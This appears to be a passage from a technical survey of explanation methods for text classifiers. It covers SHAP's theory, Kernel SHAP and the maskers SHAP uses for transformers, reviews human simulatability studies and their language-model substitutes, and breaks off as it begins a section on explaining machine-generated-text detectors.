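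| None | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.575 | 0.75 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| "not bad" | 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.7 |

The regression predicts 0.525 for the text it is supposed to explain, and it misses each of the four texts by 0.175. SHAP matches the empty text and the full text exactly but is off by 0.35 on both single-word texts. No linear model fits all four, so the methods can differ only in where the error falls. SHAP's error falls on the single-word texts, which a reader would need to predict the effect of a deletion.

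Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, addressed this problem by scoring pairs of features as well as single ones. In the example, "not" gets −0.1, "bad" gets −0.4, and their combination gets +0.7. Starting from 0.5, these scores reproduce all four confidences exactly and show that the combination matters most. However, a text of 20 words has 190 pairs, and larger combinations can matter too, so the explanation soon becomes too long to read.

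### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee considered explanations that consist of a starting value $\phi_0$ plus one score for each visible word. LIME's linear models have this form, as do the explanations of several other methods. They asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy corresponds to the completeness of integrated gradients: the starting value and the scores add up to the classifier's output on the text being explained. The equal-weight regression violates it, because its sum is 0.525 and the output is 0.7.
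- Missingness means that a word that is not in the text gets a score of zero. All the methods they compared already had this property.
- Consistency compares two classifiers. If a word adds at least as much in the second classifier as in the first, whichever other words are visible, its score must not be lower in the second.

Lundberg and colleagues illustrated a violation of consistency with two small decision trees for estimating disease risk. The first gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. The second adds 10 for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more in it. An older method, due to Saabas, follows the patient's path down the tree and assigns each symptom the change in the average prediction at its branch. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives cough 40 points in the first tree but only 25 in the second, because the second tree happens to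 split on cough first. SHAP averages over both orders, and its score for cough rises from 30 to 35.

The uniqueness theorem states that the Shapley values are the only scores of this form with all three properties. Lundberg and Lee based it on a 1985 proof by the economist Peyton Young, which also assumes symmetry, meaning that two players who always add the same amount must get the same share. A shorter early version of their paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), listed symmetry among the assumptions, but the 2017 paper calls it redundant.

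The claim that three properties are enough to determine the Shapley values appears to be a mistake. A method that adds the words in reading order, without averaging over other orders, also has all three. For "not bad" it gives −0.1 to "not" and +0.3 to "bad". The scores add up to 0.2, absent words get zero, and consistency holds because each score is one of the differences that the condition compares. But these scores are not the Shapley values. The method lacks symmetry, because when two words affect the output only together, it gives all the credit to the later one. The theorem therefore needs symmetry as a fourth property, though this makes no practical difference to SHAP, whose values are symmetric anyway.

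A more important limit is that the theorem applies only after someone has decided how to hide a word, as Lundberg and Lee state. Suppose the classifier's confidence with every word hidden were 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the other three confidences stayed the same. The Shapley values would then be 0.45 for "not" and 0.15 for "bad", so "bad" would count in favour of a positive review. Each set of scores is still unique in the theorem's sense, given its own starting confidence.

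The relative sizes of SHAP scores also depend on the scale. Many users of SHAP explain the log-odds of a prediction, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a confidence $p$, instead of the confidence itself. In the original example, the log-odds scores are 1.32 for "not" and −0.47 for "bad". "Bad" therefore has more than a third of the weight of "not", compared with a fifth when SHAP divides up the confidence.

The theorem does not show that one score per word is enough to describe a classifier, and none of its properties concerns how a reader will interpret the scores.

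### Kernel SHAP and the cost of exact values

The exact calculation needs the classifier's confidence for every subset of the words. A text of 20 words has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, subsets, and each further word doubles the number. Lundberg and Lee therefore looked for a way to estimate the values from a sample, and found that LIME's regression would do it if the weights were different. They called the result Kernel SHAP. It drops LIME's penalty for complexity, keeps the squared error, and gives an altered copy $z'$ with $|z'|$ visible words the weight

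$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

With 20 words, a copy missing one word gets a weight of 0.05, and so does a copy with only one word left. A copy with ten words gets about 0.000001, but there are 184,756 different ten-word copies, so their combined weight is about a fifth that of the 20 single-word copies. For the full text and the empty text, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. This forces the regression to match both exactly, which is how Kernel SHAP achieves local accuracy. In practice, the program builds these two conditions into the equations, so it never handles an infinite number.

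Unlike LIME, Kernel SHAP gives heavy weight to copies of the text that have lost nearly all their words, because these show a word's effect when few others are present. The choice of weights can change an explanation substantially. In Lundberg and Lee's 2016 tests on a decision tree with ten inputs, some effects had the opposite direction under LIME's weights.

Kernel SHAP returns the exact Shapley values if it queries the classifier on every subset of a text's words. The documentation of SHAP, the software library that Lundberg started, gives a default of $2M + 2048$ queries per prediction for a text of $M$ words. That covers every subset for texts of up to 11 words. A 20-word text gets 2,088 queries, which cover only 0.2% of the subsets, so its scores are estimates. Lundberg and Lee tested Kernel SHAP on two decision trees and found that its estimates were more accurate than those from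 an earlier method, which samples orders at random, for the same number of queries.

Since version 0.47 of the library, Kernel SHAP keeps only ten features by default and selects them with Lasso, much as the original LIME did. The ten scores still add up to the full difference in output, so the explanation of a 200-word review looks complete even though 190 words score zero and the other ten scores include their shares.

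Lundberg and colleagues found a much faster algorithm for decision trees, which calculates exact SHAP values from the structure of the trees. It took 0.08 seconds to calculate them for a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 inputs. A BERT-style model has no comparable structure, so anyone who wants SHAP scores for one has to approximate them.

### Hiding and grouping words for a transformer

Lundberg and Lee defined the value of a set of visible words as the model's average output over everything the hidden words might have been. For "not" in "not bad", this means averaging over all the words that could plausibly follow "not". This average is very hard to calculate for real language, so Lundberg and Lee suggested simplifications, such as treating the features as independent, even though words in a sentence depend heavily on each other.

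For text, the library simplifies further. According to its documentation page, SHAP's text masker, the component that hides words, replaces each hidden token with the mask token of the classifier's own tokenizer, or with an ellipsis if there is none. BERT's mask token marked missing words during pretraining, so the network has been trained on it, though the labelled texts used for fine-tuning normally don't contain it. The masker can also collapse several hidden tokens in a row into one placeholder. It produces only one masked text for each subset, so it doesn't average over possible words.

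Film reviews often have several hundred tokens, too many to mask in every combination. For such texts SHAP has a Partition explainer, which arranges the tokens in a tree, with neighbouring tokens in small groups nested inside larger ones. It divides the total between the largest groups, then divides each group's share among its parts, and so on down to single tokens. The documentation calls the results Owen values, after another rule from game theory, but a contributor on GitHub has objected that they are really Winter values, a version for groups nested at several levels. On a balanced tree the exact calculation takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of tokens. For 20 tokens that is 400, instead of about a million for every combination.

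The grouping changes the scores. Suppose a classifier's confidence rises by 0.6 only if three particular words are all present. Their Shapley values are 0.2 each. If the tree puts the first two words in one group, the group and the third word get 0.3 each, so the first two words get 0.15 each. The third word now looks twice as important as either of the others, even though all three are equally necessary.

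The *text plot* example in SHAP's documentation applies the library to film reviews and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It explains the model's output in log-odds. For the first review, the starting value is −2.17 and the final output is 3.63, which correspond to confidences of 0.10 and 0.97. The highest scores belong to "But" (2.49), "lovable" (2.39) and "impressive" (2.22). "But" presumably scores so high because it turns the review from complaints to praise, though a reader cannot tell that from the number.

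With every word hidden, this classifier is 90% confident that the review is negative. The scores therefore measure the change from a strongly negative starting point, and they would add up to +2.17 even for a review on which the classifier was exactly undecided. The starting point also varies between reviews. For another, much longer review on the page, it is −0.72, or 0.33 confidence that the review is positive, although the classifier again received only placeholders.

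To save time, the program often queries the classifier fewer times than there are tokens in the text, so it leaves some groups of tokens undivided and reports one score for each group. The sentence "Many of the jokes fall flat." gets a single score of −0.78, which is easy enough to interpret. A 157-token passage in the longer review also gets a single score, −0.09, which could mean that nothing in the passage mattered or that strong positive and negative words cancelled each other out.

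### People dividing credit

Lundberg and Lee wanted to show that SHAP agrees with human judgement better than other methods do. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and described a tiny function to them in each of two experiments. In the first, 30 people were told that a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. They then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the second, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men. The most common answer in both experiments agreed with SHAP, and the researchers report much weaker agreement with LIME and with DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks.

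These tests were not very demanding. Fever and cough have identical roles in the sickness score, so anyone who treats them equally and makes the parts add up to 2 gets SHAP's answer of 1 each. The profit question is a little harder, because $3, $2 and $0 is not the only sensible division. But the paper reports only the most common answers, not how many people gave them.

Before publication, a NIPS (now NeurIPS) reviewer of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) raised a related objection, calling the claim that SHAP is a superior form of explanation contentious and writing that the two cases had been chosen to favour it. The reviewer's counterexample was an artificial neuron that outputs zero unless its input matches a pattern well enough. If an image doesn't match, people might say that no pixel mattered, while SHAP may give positive scores to the pixels that fit the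 pattern and negative scores to the rest. Those scores are defensible but not intuitive. Another reviewer thought that local accuracy was too restrictive. The first reviewer still recommended acceptance, mainly for the theory and for Kernel SHAP, and later noted that the revised paper had dealt with the concerns. The paper's evidence from people still came from two hand-made functions.

Later tests followed the same design. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the first of the two disease trees and told them that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80 because of fever and cough. When asked to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, people most often gave 30 to each, as SHAP does. This tree also treats the two symptoms equally. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to 12 scenarios with simple models, and methods based on Shapley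 values agreed with the human consensus in every one.

All of these experiments assume, as Lundberg and Lee openly stated, that a good explanation of a model should agree with the explanations of people who understand that model. This is a reasonable requirement, but it does not test whether the explanation helps anyone. The participants worked out scores from a function they fully knew, whereas someone who uses SHAP on a text classifier wants to learn about the function from the scores. This is much harder because different functions can produce the same scores, as with integrated gradients and LIME.

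The sickness score shows how badly SHAP values can mislead. SHAP gives fever and cough +1 each. A function in which each symptom adds one point would get exactly the same values, and most people who saw only the values would imagine that function. They would expect a patient with both symptoms who recovers from the fever to drop from 2 to 1, but under the function in the experiment, the patient's score rises to 5. The participants who answered +1 and +1 were not misled, because they already knew the function.

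### An earlier experiment with prediction

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) had already run a better test in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*. They tested whether explanations based on Shapley values help people predict a model's output on new cases. Their participants were 122 computer science students, who worked with pencil and paper for up to eight minutes per task.

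In each task, students saw seven cases with a model's predictions and had to predict the output for four new cases. One model used a cricket's length, the humidity and the temperature to predict how many times the cricket chirps per minute, but only the temperature mattered. The other used an insecticide's type, its amount and the temperature, which was irrelevant, to predict what percentage of insects the insecticide would kill. Each student did one task without explanations and then one with them. For 56 students, the second task repeated the first. The other 66 switched to the other model, so they could not benefit from having seen the same cases before.

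The students' errors were smaller with explanations in every group and on both tasks. This is evidence of real learning, since the new cases came without explanations. But as in the husky experiment, the explanations always came second, so even students who switched models may have improved through practice at this kind of puzzle. Štrumbelj and Kononenko thought this unlikely because the tasks were short and simple, but reversing the order for half of the students would have settled the question.

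The explanations in the cricket task worked so well because they effectively revealed the whole model. In all seven cases, length and humidity have a score of 0, and the temperature score rises by about 7.5 for every degree. Subtracting the temperature score from the prediction always leaves 112 chirps. A student who notices this can start from the case at 28 degrees, which has a score of +60, and work out that at 29 degrees the score should be about 67.5 and the prediction about 180, which is correct.

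They could do so because the output depended on a single number, and the other features never changed that number's effect. When features do not interact, subtracting a Shapley value gives the right answer, and the problem with "not bad" cannot arise. A text classifier has thousands of possible words instead of three features. Most new texts contain words that the earlier explanations never covered, and in a BERT-style model the effect of each word depends on the words around it.

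## Simulation tests of whether people can predict a classifier

Researchers have tested whether explanations help people predict the outputs of several kinds of neural network. On text, predictions improved greatly only in tests where participants could see the explanation of the text they had to judge.

### Guessing a prediction from highlighted words

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) trained a simple neural network with 512 hidden units on film reviews, and another on the newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity. Workers on CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks, read a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed which class the network had chosen. The instructions included examples of wrong predictions, so that workers would not simply give the correct label. More than 400 workers took part for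 each dataset, giving 15,300 answers in total.

The highlighted words came from LIME, one of two simpler methods, or a random draw. One simpler method deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence falls, and the other uses the gradient.

| Source of the highlighted words | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroup messages |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 52.2% | 61.6% |
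| LIME with 500 altered copies | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME with 5,000 altered copies | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 85.1% | 79.0% |

Every method did much better than random highlights, and the simpler methods did about as well as LIME. The gains were largest on the network's errors. When the network misclassified a positive review as negative, workers shown ten random highlights guessed its output correctly 35.5% of the time, presumably because they could see the review was positive. With ten words highlighted by LIME using 5,000 copies, workers were right 74.8% of the time.

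However, these workers could guess the prediction from the highlighted words without understanding the network. In one of Nguyen's examples, a reviewer is disappointed by a Steve Martin film, but the network predicts "positive" and the highlights include "funniest" and "hilarious". A worker who sees those two words can guess the prediction without learning anything that would help with the next review.

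Random highlights are also a poor substitute for no highlights. Workers shown ten random highlights were right only 48.4% of the time on negative reviews that the network had classified correctly. They would surely have done better by ignoring the highlights and judging the review itself, so the random words probably misled them and made the other methods look more helpful than they were.

Workers did pay attention to the words. When Nguyen replaced some of the ten words chosen by the gradient method with random ones, their accuracy on positive reviews that the classifier had classified correctly fell from 94.0% with no replacements to 82.4% with four and 73.6% with eight.

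Workers sometimes guessed wrong even when the highlights were accurate. The film review network had learned to associate the names "quentin" and "clint" with praise. When these names appeared among the highlights for a wrong positive prediction, most workers guessed "negative". In another case, the email network confidently assigned a message from the atheism group to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "seminary", which were more common in the Christian messages, but workers guessed atheism. People cannot predict the output from highlights like these because they don't know which class "thank" counts towards. Nguyen suggested also showing how often each word occurs in each class.

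Nguyen's study also shows that the usual deletion measures of faithfulness are a limited substitute for tests on people. Workers tended to guess better when deleting the chosen words lowered the network's confidence more, but the relationship was only moderate. On film reviews, a statistical model that combined a deletion measure with the network's confidence and the type of error explained less than a fifth of the variation in workers' accuracy.

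### Three tasks with a convolutional network

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) compared nine explanation methods on three tasks. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which detect short phrases typical of a class. Some classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, and others sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics. The participants were 367 Mechanical Turk workers for the reviews and 121 people with a university education in science or engineering for the abstracts.

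Each explanation contained up to three words or phrases for a class. An explanation method gained 1 point for a correct answer if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and lost the same amount for a wrong answer. The table gives average scores for the reviews, then for the abstracts.

| Task | LIME | Random words | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two networks | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.07 / 0.12 |
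| Guess the class from the explanation alone | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.69 / 0.70 |
| Guess the true class when the network is unsure | 0.02 / −0.02 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.17 |

LIME was the best method for the middle task but did not help with the other two. In the middle task, participants saw only three words, and a method scored well if they named the class the network had predicted. Even when the network was wrong, LIME scored 0.64 on both datasets. The task therefore measures how clearly an explanation reveals the network's prediction.

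Choosing between two networks resembles the newsgroup experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues, in which workers did well, but on the product reviews no method was significantly better than random highlights. The results probably differ because the classifiers had different flaws. The worse newsgroup classifier relied on words like "Posting", which are obviously irrelevant to religion. The worse review network had gone through its training data once instead of eight times, so its highlighted words were probably only a little less apt. On the abstracts, where the worse network had seen only narrow subtopics such as quantum physics, some methods that highlight phrases helped a little, but only when both networks were right.

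Appearance also influenced the choice. When two explanations were similar in quality, participants preferred the one with more highlighted text, and they marked down fragments that looked odd, such as one that ran from the end of one sentence into the next.

In the last task, participants had to work out the true class from the predicted class, its probability, and the evidence for and against it, without seeing the text. When the network was wrong, every method had a negative average score, so people mostly failed to correct the error. LIME's single words were hard to use without their context. For one lukewarm review of a kitchen utensil, LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence for a positive rating, although the reviewer had written that the handles *didn't* fit comfortably.

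The best score on this task for the product reviews, 0.10, came from a method that picks phrases using a decision tree trained to imitate the network's final layers. The tree itself would be little use as an explanation, because it needed more than 5,500 nodes for each class to reach a fidelity score of 0.85.

### Testing people before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal wanted to measure only what people had learned from the explanations. They tested 32 undergraduates in person, who had each taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten students took a second test with a different method and dataset. After some exclusions, 39 tests and 2,166 responses remained.

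One of the two classifiers labelled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The film review classifier was a BiLSTM, an older type of network than BERT that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. It labelled 80.9% of its test sentences correctly.

In the forward test, students first studied 16 examples with their true labels and the classifier's predictions. They then predicted the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the output for the same new inputs again. They never saw explanations of the new inputs.

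In the counterfactual test, students saw an input with its true label and the classifier's prediction, next to an edited version of the input. For film reviews, a program had replaced a few words with similar ones. Students predicted the classifier's output for the edited version, first without help and then with an explanation of the *original* input. This test relies less on memory because students can see the relevant explanation as they predict.

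Hase and Bansal balanced both tests. In the forward test, the classifier was right on half of the inputs in each class, so a student who always gave the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the prediction. The students knew the tests were balanced. Before they saw any explanations, they averaged 62.7% on film reviews and 70.7% on census records.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations. But participants always saw the explanations second, as in the husky experiment, so practice may have added to the gains, although it cannot explain why most of the gains were small.

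### Film reviews and census records

Students saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five features with their weights, and Anchors gave a rule. The "decision boundary" method showed a series of edits that ended in a different prediction. The prototype method showed the most similar example from a stored set, and a composite combined all four. The study did not test SHAP. The table shows the change in accuracy across the forward and counterfactual tests combined, in percentage points with a 95% confidence interval. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

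| Explanation | Film reviews | p | Census records | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | .834 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | .014 |
| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | .704 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | .234 |
| Prototypes | +3.68 ± 9.67 | .421 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | .711 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | .756 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | .271 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | .486 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | .952 |

No method clearly helped with film reviews. LIME may still have an effect on text, because its interval runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 10.6, so the experiment cannot rule out a gain of ten points, which would be very useful. The intervals are wide because few people took each test. Hase and Bansal assigned students at random until every combination of method and dataset had at least three complete tests, then gave the remaining students the composite. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of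 the amount of data, so narrowing LIME's to about 3 points either side would take roughly ten times as much data.

The gain of 11.25 points on census records is the only significant result in the table. Even if none of the explanations worked, the chance that at least one of ten comparisons would have a p-value of .014 or lower is about 13%, so the finding needs replication.

LIME may plausibly work better on records than on text, though. Every census record has the same fields, such as age and education, so what a student learns about education from one record applies to the next. Much less carries over from one film review to another.

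When Hase and Bansal combined the two datasets and separated the two kinds of test, prototypes did best. They raised accuracy by 9.53 points in the counterfactual test (± 8.55, p = .032), but accuracy fell by 2.64 points in the forward test, well within the margin of error. Perhaps people can use a similar example when it is in front of them but not when they have to remember it. The comparison with LIME is not quite fair, because the prototype method is itself a classifier, so students who saw prototypes were predicting a different network from the one that LIME explained.

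### Ratings, and two edited sentences

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" On film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78, and Anchors had 3.86, but neither clearly improved the students' accuracy.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether students were more likely to correctly predict the classifier's output on an edited input when they had rated the explanation highly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings may therefore be modestly related to usefulness, but this study found no evidence that they are.

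One of the edited sentences shows how an explanation can help. The classifier called "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and the edit changed it to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks", which the edit replaced with a similar word. These weights suggested that the prediction would stay positive, and it did. The share of correct responses rose from 3 of 6 before the explanations to 5 of 6 with LIME or prototypes.

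The classifier also rated another sentence, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", positive, but its prediction changed to negative when the edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". Only 7 of 13 responses were correct with explanations, and no method improved on the first round. LIME's starting value was 0.91 and its five words all had weights smaller than 0.04, so participants had no reason to expect from its explanation that changing three of them would change the prediction. The Anchors rule was that the prediction stays positive if "bittersweet" is present, so it no longer applied after the edit removed that word.

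The failure points to a general limit of word attributions, which describe only the words already in a text. Predicting what would happen if "devoid" replaced "human" requires knowing the effect of "devoid", not just the effect of deleting "human". Some of the difficulty also comes from the edits, which often produced sentences that no reviewer would write.

### BERT and random highlights

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) ran a small forward test on BERT. They fine-tuned it on IMDb film reviews, which it classified with 93.5% accuracy. Each of 30 crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with explanations, then predicted BERT's output for 20 new reviews without explanations. BERT was right on half of the reviews.

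One group of workers saw highlights from LIME, another saw highlights on the words with the largest BERT attention weights, and the third saw random highlights.

| Highlights during training | Accuracy on new reviews |
|---|---|
| LIME | 68.0% |
| Attention | 69.0% |
| Random | 75.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant (p = .35 for random highlights against LIME, .14 for random against attention, and .87 for LIME against attention). The results therefore don't show that LIME made people worse at predicting BERT.

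The random highlights served as a placebo. Nguyen also compared real highlights with random ones and found an advantage of more than 25 points for most methods on film reviews, whereas Pruthi and colleagues found no sign of an advantage. The classifiers and the number of answers differed, but the main reason is probably that Nguyen's workers could see the highlights on the reviews they were guessing about, and random highlights do much more harm then than when people can forget them before the test.

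LIME might have helped more if Pruthi and colleagues had drawn more altered copies of each review. They drew only twice as many copies as the review had tokens, so a 250-token review had 500 copies instead of the usual 5,000. Burger and colleagues found that LIME's explanations of film reviews change considerably with so few copies. However, the attention highlights did not have this problem and did no better than LIME.

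Pruthi and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to learn how a model behaves from a fixed set of examples, and suggested letting them query the model with their own inputs. Arora and colleagues tested a similar idea on BERT with hotel reviews. Other researchers have since asked people to predict the outputs of detectors of machine-generated text.

Some later tests omit the safeguards that Hase and Bansal introduced. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a forward test on beer reviews and news articles, with explanations that score broader concepts instead of words. Participants predicted the output for 20 texts from each dataset, first without and then with an explanation of the same text. The researchers chose texts on which the methods were 80% to 90% accurate. Participants could therefore predict at least 80% of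 the outputs by giving each text its correct label, and the explanations could reveal some of the incorrect outputs.

### Training a program to take the test

A study with people large enough to detect a gain of a few points would be expensive. Pruthi and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the participants with a second network, the student, which learns to imitate the classifier, called the teacher. Researchers train one student on texts with the teacher's predictions, and another on the same texts and predictions plus highlighted words. Both then predict the teacher's output on new texts without highlights. The measure is simulation accuracy,

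$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

which is the share of new texts $x$ on which the student $f_S$ gives the same output as the teacher $f_T$. The value of the explanations is the difference in $A$ between the two students.

A student network has to be trained to use the highlights. In one version, an extra term in the training objective pulls the student's attention towards the highlighted words. In the other, the student has to predict both the teacher's output and which words are highlighted.

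Pruthi and colleagues first checked the approach with human explanations, which were passages people had marked in film reviews as support for their own verdicts. With 600 training reviews, these marks raised a BERT student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. The student improved less as the researchers made the explanations worse by randomly deleting more of the marks.

The next step was to compare attribution methods, with BERT as the teacher. Each method highlighted the top tenth of the tokens. A BERT student that trained on 1,000 reviews and used the highlights to direct its attention had these results:

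| Highlights during training | Simulation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5% |
| Random | 90.6% |
| Position reveals the prediction | 82.8% |
| LIME | 91.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% |
| Attention | 93.9% |

The row after "Random" is a check for leaked answers. Its highlights cover the first tenth of the review if the prediction is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. They would give a perfect score in any test that shows explanations, but here they lowered the score. The result was less clear for a BiLSTM student trained on 4,000 reviews. The same meaningless highlights raised its score from 71.1% to 77.4%, slightly above LIME's 77.1%, although the paper does not mark the gain as significant. With 8,000 reviews, the gain almost disappeared. Perhaps any extra task helps a weak student that has little data.

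Attention was the best or close to the best method for every kind of student, while LIME usually ranked in the middle or lower. But LIME came first on two measures of faithfulness that delete words and record the change in BERT's output. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LIME learns from texts with missing words, so it has an advantage on measures that use such texts. The words LIME chose overlapped with those of the other methods by only 11% to 16%, when random choices would overlap by 10%.

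Attention highlights were the most useful to the student networks, but people who saw them scored six points lower than people who saw random highlights. The human test therefore does not support the students' ranking, though it had too few workers to be evidence against it. There are good reasons to expect people and networks to differ. The students learned from at least a thousand reviews and had a built-in mechanism for using the highlights, whereas people had 40 reviews and their own ideas about what makes a review positive.

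*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also trains networks to stand in for people, with a separate network for each type of explanation. It justifies this by saying that a positive correlation between simulatability and people's judgements of usefulness is established. The studies discussed here do not support so strong a claim, since Hase and Bansal found no such correlation among the students they tested. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) applies the student approach to translation.

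### Simulated users

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trains a program on the same information that participants in a planned study would receive, and uses its accuracy to decide which explanations are worth testing on people. If the program cannot extract the answer from an explanation, people are unlikely to either.

Their simulation of Hase and Bansal's forward test used the census records. After 16 training examples, the program predicted the classifier correctly 94.2% of the time with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% without explanations. The students' results ranked the same way, at 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7%.

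The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The program saw the explanation of each record it had to classify, whereas Hase and Bansal's students did not in the forward test. LIME's weights largely reveal the output, which probably explains why the program reached 100% with more training. The human figures also appear to come from the table that combines forward and counterfactual tests. Finally, two rankings of only three conditions can easily agree by chance.

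A new experiment by Chen and colleagues is more convincing. They asked people whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased, with 20 Mechanical Turk workers for each type of explanation. The program had done far better with LIME than with SHAP, and so did the workers, who got 69.4% right with LIME, 41.4% with SHAP and 48.6% without an explanation. LIME's weights are slopes, so people can read the answer from them almost directly. A SHAP score measures how much a feature's present value contributed, and a positive score does not mean that a higher value would raise the output. The workers who saw SHAP scores did slightly worse than chance, perhaps because some of them read the scores as slopes, but they did not do significantly worse than those who saw no explanation.

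In another task, people had to detect whether someone had corrupted the training data by filling in missing values. This time SHAP helped both the program and people much more than LIME did. An explanation can therefore be useful for one task but not for another. Both experiments used tabular data. Chen and colleagues stress that their programs do not model human biases and are meant to guide studies with people, not replace them.

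### Language models as participants and judges

A large language model can take a simulation test without special training. Researchers put a classifier's predictions and explanations in the prompt and ask the model to predict the classifier's output on a new text. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can ignore the explanations and still often match the classifier by classifying the text itself, just as a person can by guessing the true label. One version of the prompt tells the model to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree". Balancing the test between correct and incorrect predictions, as Hase and Bansal did, would also make this strategy less effective.

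Other researchers ask language models to judge explanations. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from LIME, SHAP and three other methods on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how far an explanation helps someone decide what to do). They prompted it to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user. All the explanations concerned tabular data, and GPT-5.4 did not have to predict anything.

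To check GPT-5.4's ratings, the researchers had 48 people rate explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would leave. The average ratings from people and GPT-5.4 had a rank correlation of .693, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This correlation was calculated from 32 pairs of ratings, one for each of eight qualities of four explanations. Much of the agreement could come from differences between the qualities. If people and GPT-5.4 both generally rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is better. For actionability alone, the correlation was −.894, which means they ranked the explanations in nearly opposite orders, but four explanations are too few to draw a conclusion from.

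The language model's ratings of faithfulness are also doubtful. They were almost unrelated to a measure based on removing the most important features, but strongly related to how stable the explanations were. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using such ratings to screen large numbers of explanations before a study with people. Even for screening, they have the same weakness as the human ratings they imitate. Hase and Bansal's students rated LIME highest on film reviews, but did not become clearly better at predicting the classifier.

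## LIME, SHAP and Anchors tested on detectors of machine-generated text

Detectors of machine-generated text are a harder test for explanations than film review classifiers. People guessing a film review classifier's output can draw on what they know about how reviewers praise and criticise films, but few know as much about how a language model's prose differs from a human's. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tested LIME, SHAP and Anchors on three detectors, using automatic evaluations and human participants. Participants rated LIME's explanations the most useful but became worse at predicting the detector's output after seeing them. They did best with SHAP, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

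### Three detectors and 305 documents

A detector is a text classifier with two classes, human and machine. Two of the three detectors are versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one in 2023 on H3, a dataset of answers to the same questions from people and from ChatGPT. Solaiman and colleagues trained the other in 2019 to recognise the output of GPT-2, a much older language model, so ChatGPT's answers were unlike its training data. The third detector, DetectGPT, needs no labelled texts. It makes small changes to a text and measures how much they lower the probability a language model assigns to it, because the drop is usually larger for machine-written text than for human text.

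The documents came from H3 and were 50 to 150 words long. Schoenegger and colleagues excluded two parts of the dataset in which leftovers from web pages made the human texts identifiable. They used 305 of the remaining documents, on which Guo's detector was 99% accurate, Solaiman's 92% and DetectGPT 74%.

The researchers made several compromises to save computing time. DetectGPT at its normal settings would have needed about 100,000 generated texts for a single explanation, so they used a smaller language model and made 5 changed versions of each text instead of 100. They also limited LIME to 1,000 altered copies for the RoBERTa detectors and 500 for DetectGPT, so that it took about as long as SHAP. This makes the comparison fair in terms of computing time, but LIME's default is 5,000 copies, and its explanations of BERT-style models are less stable with so few.

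### Five automated experiments

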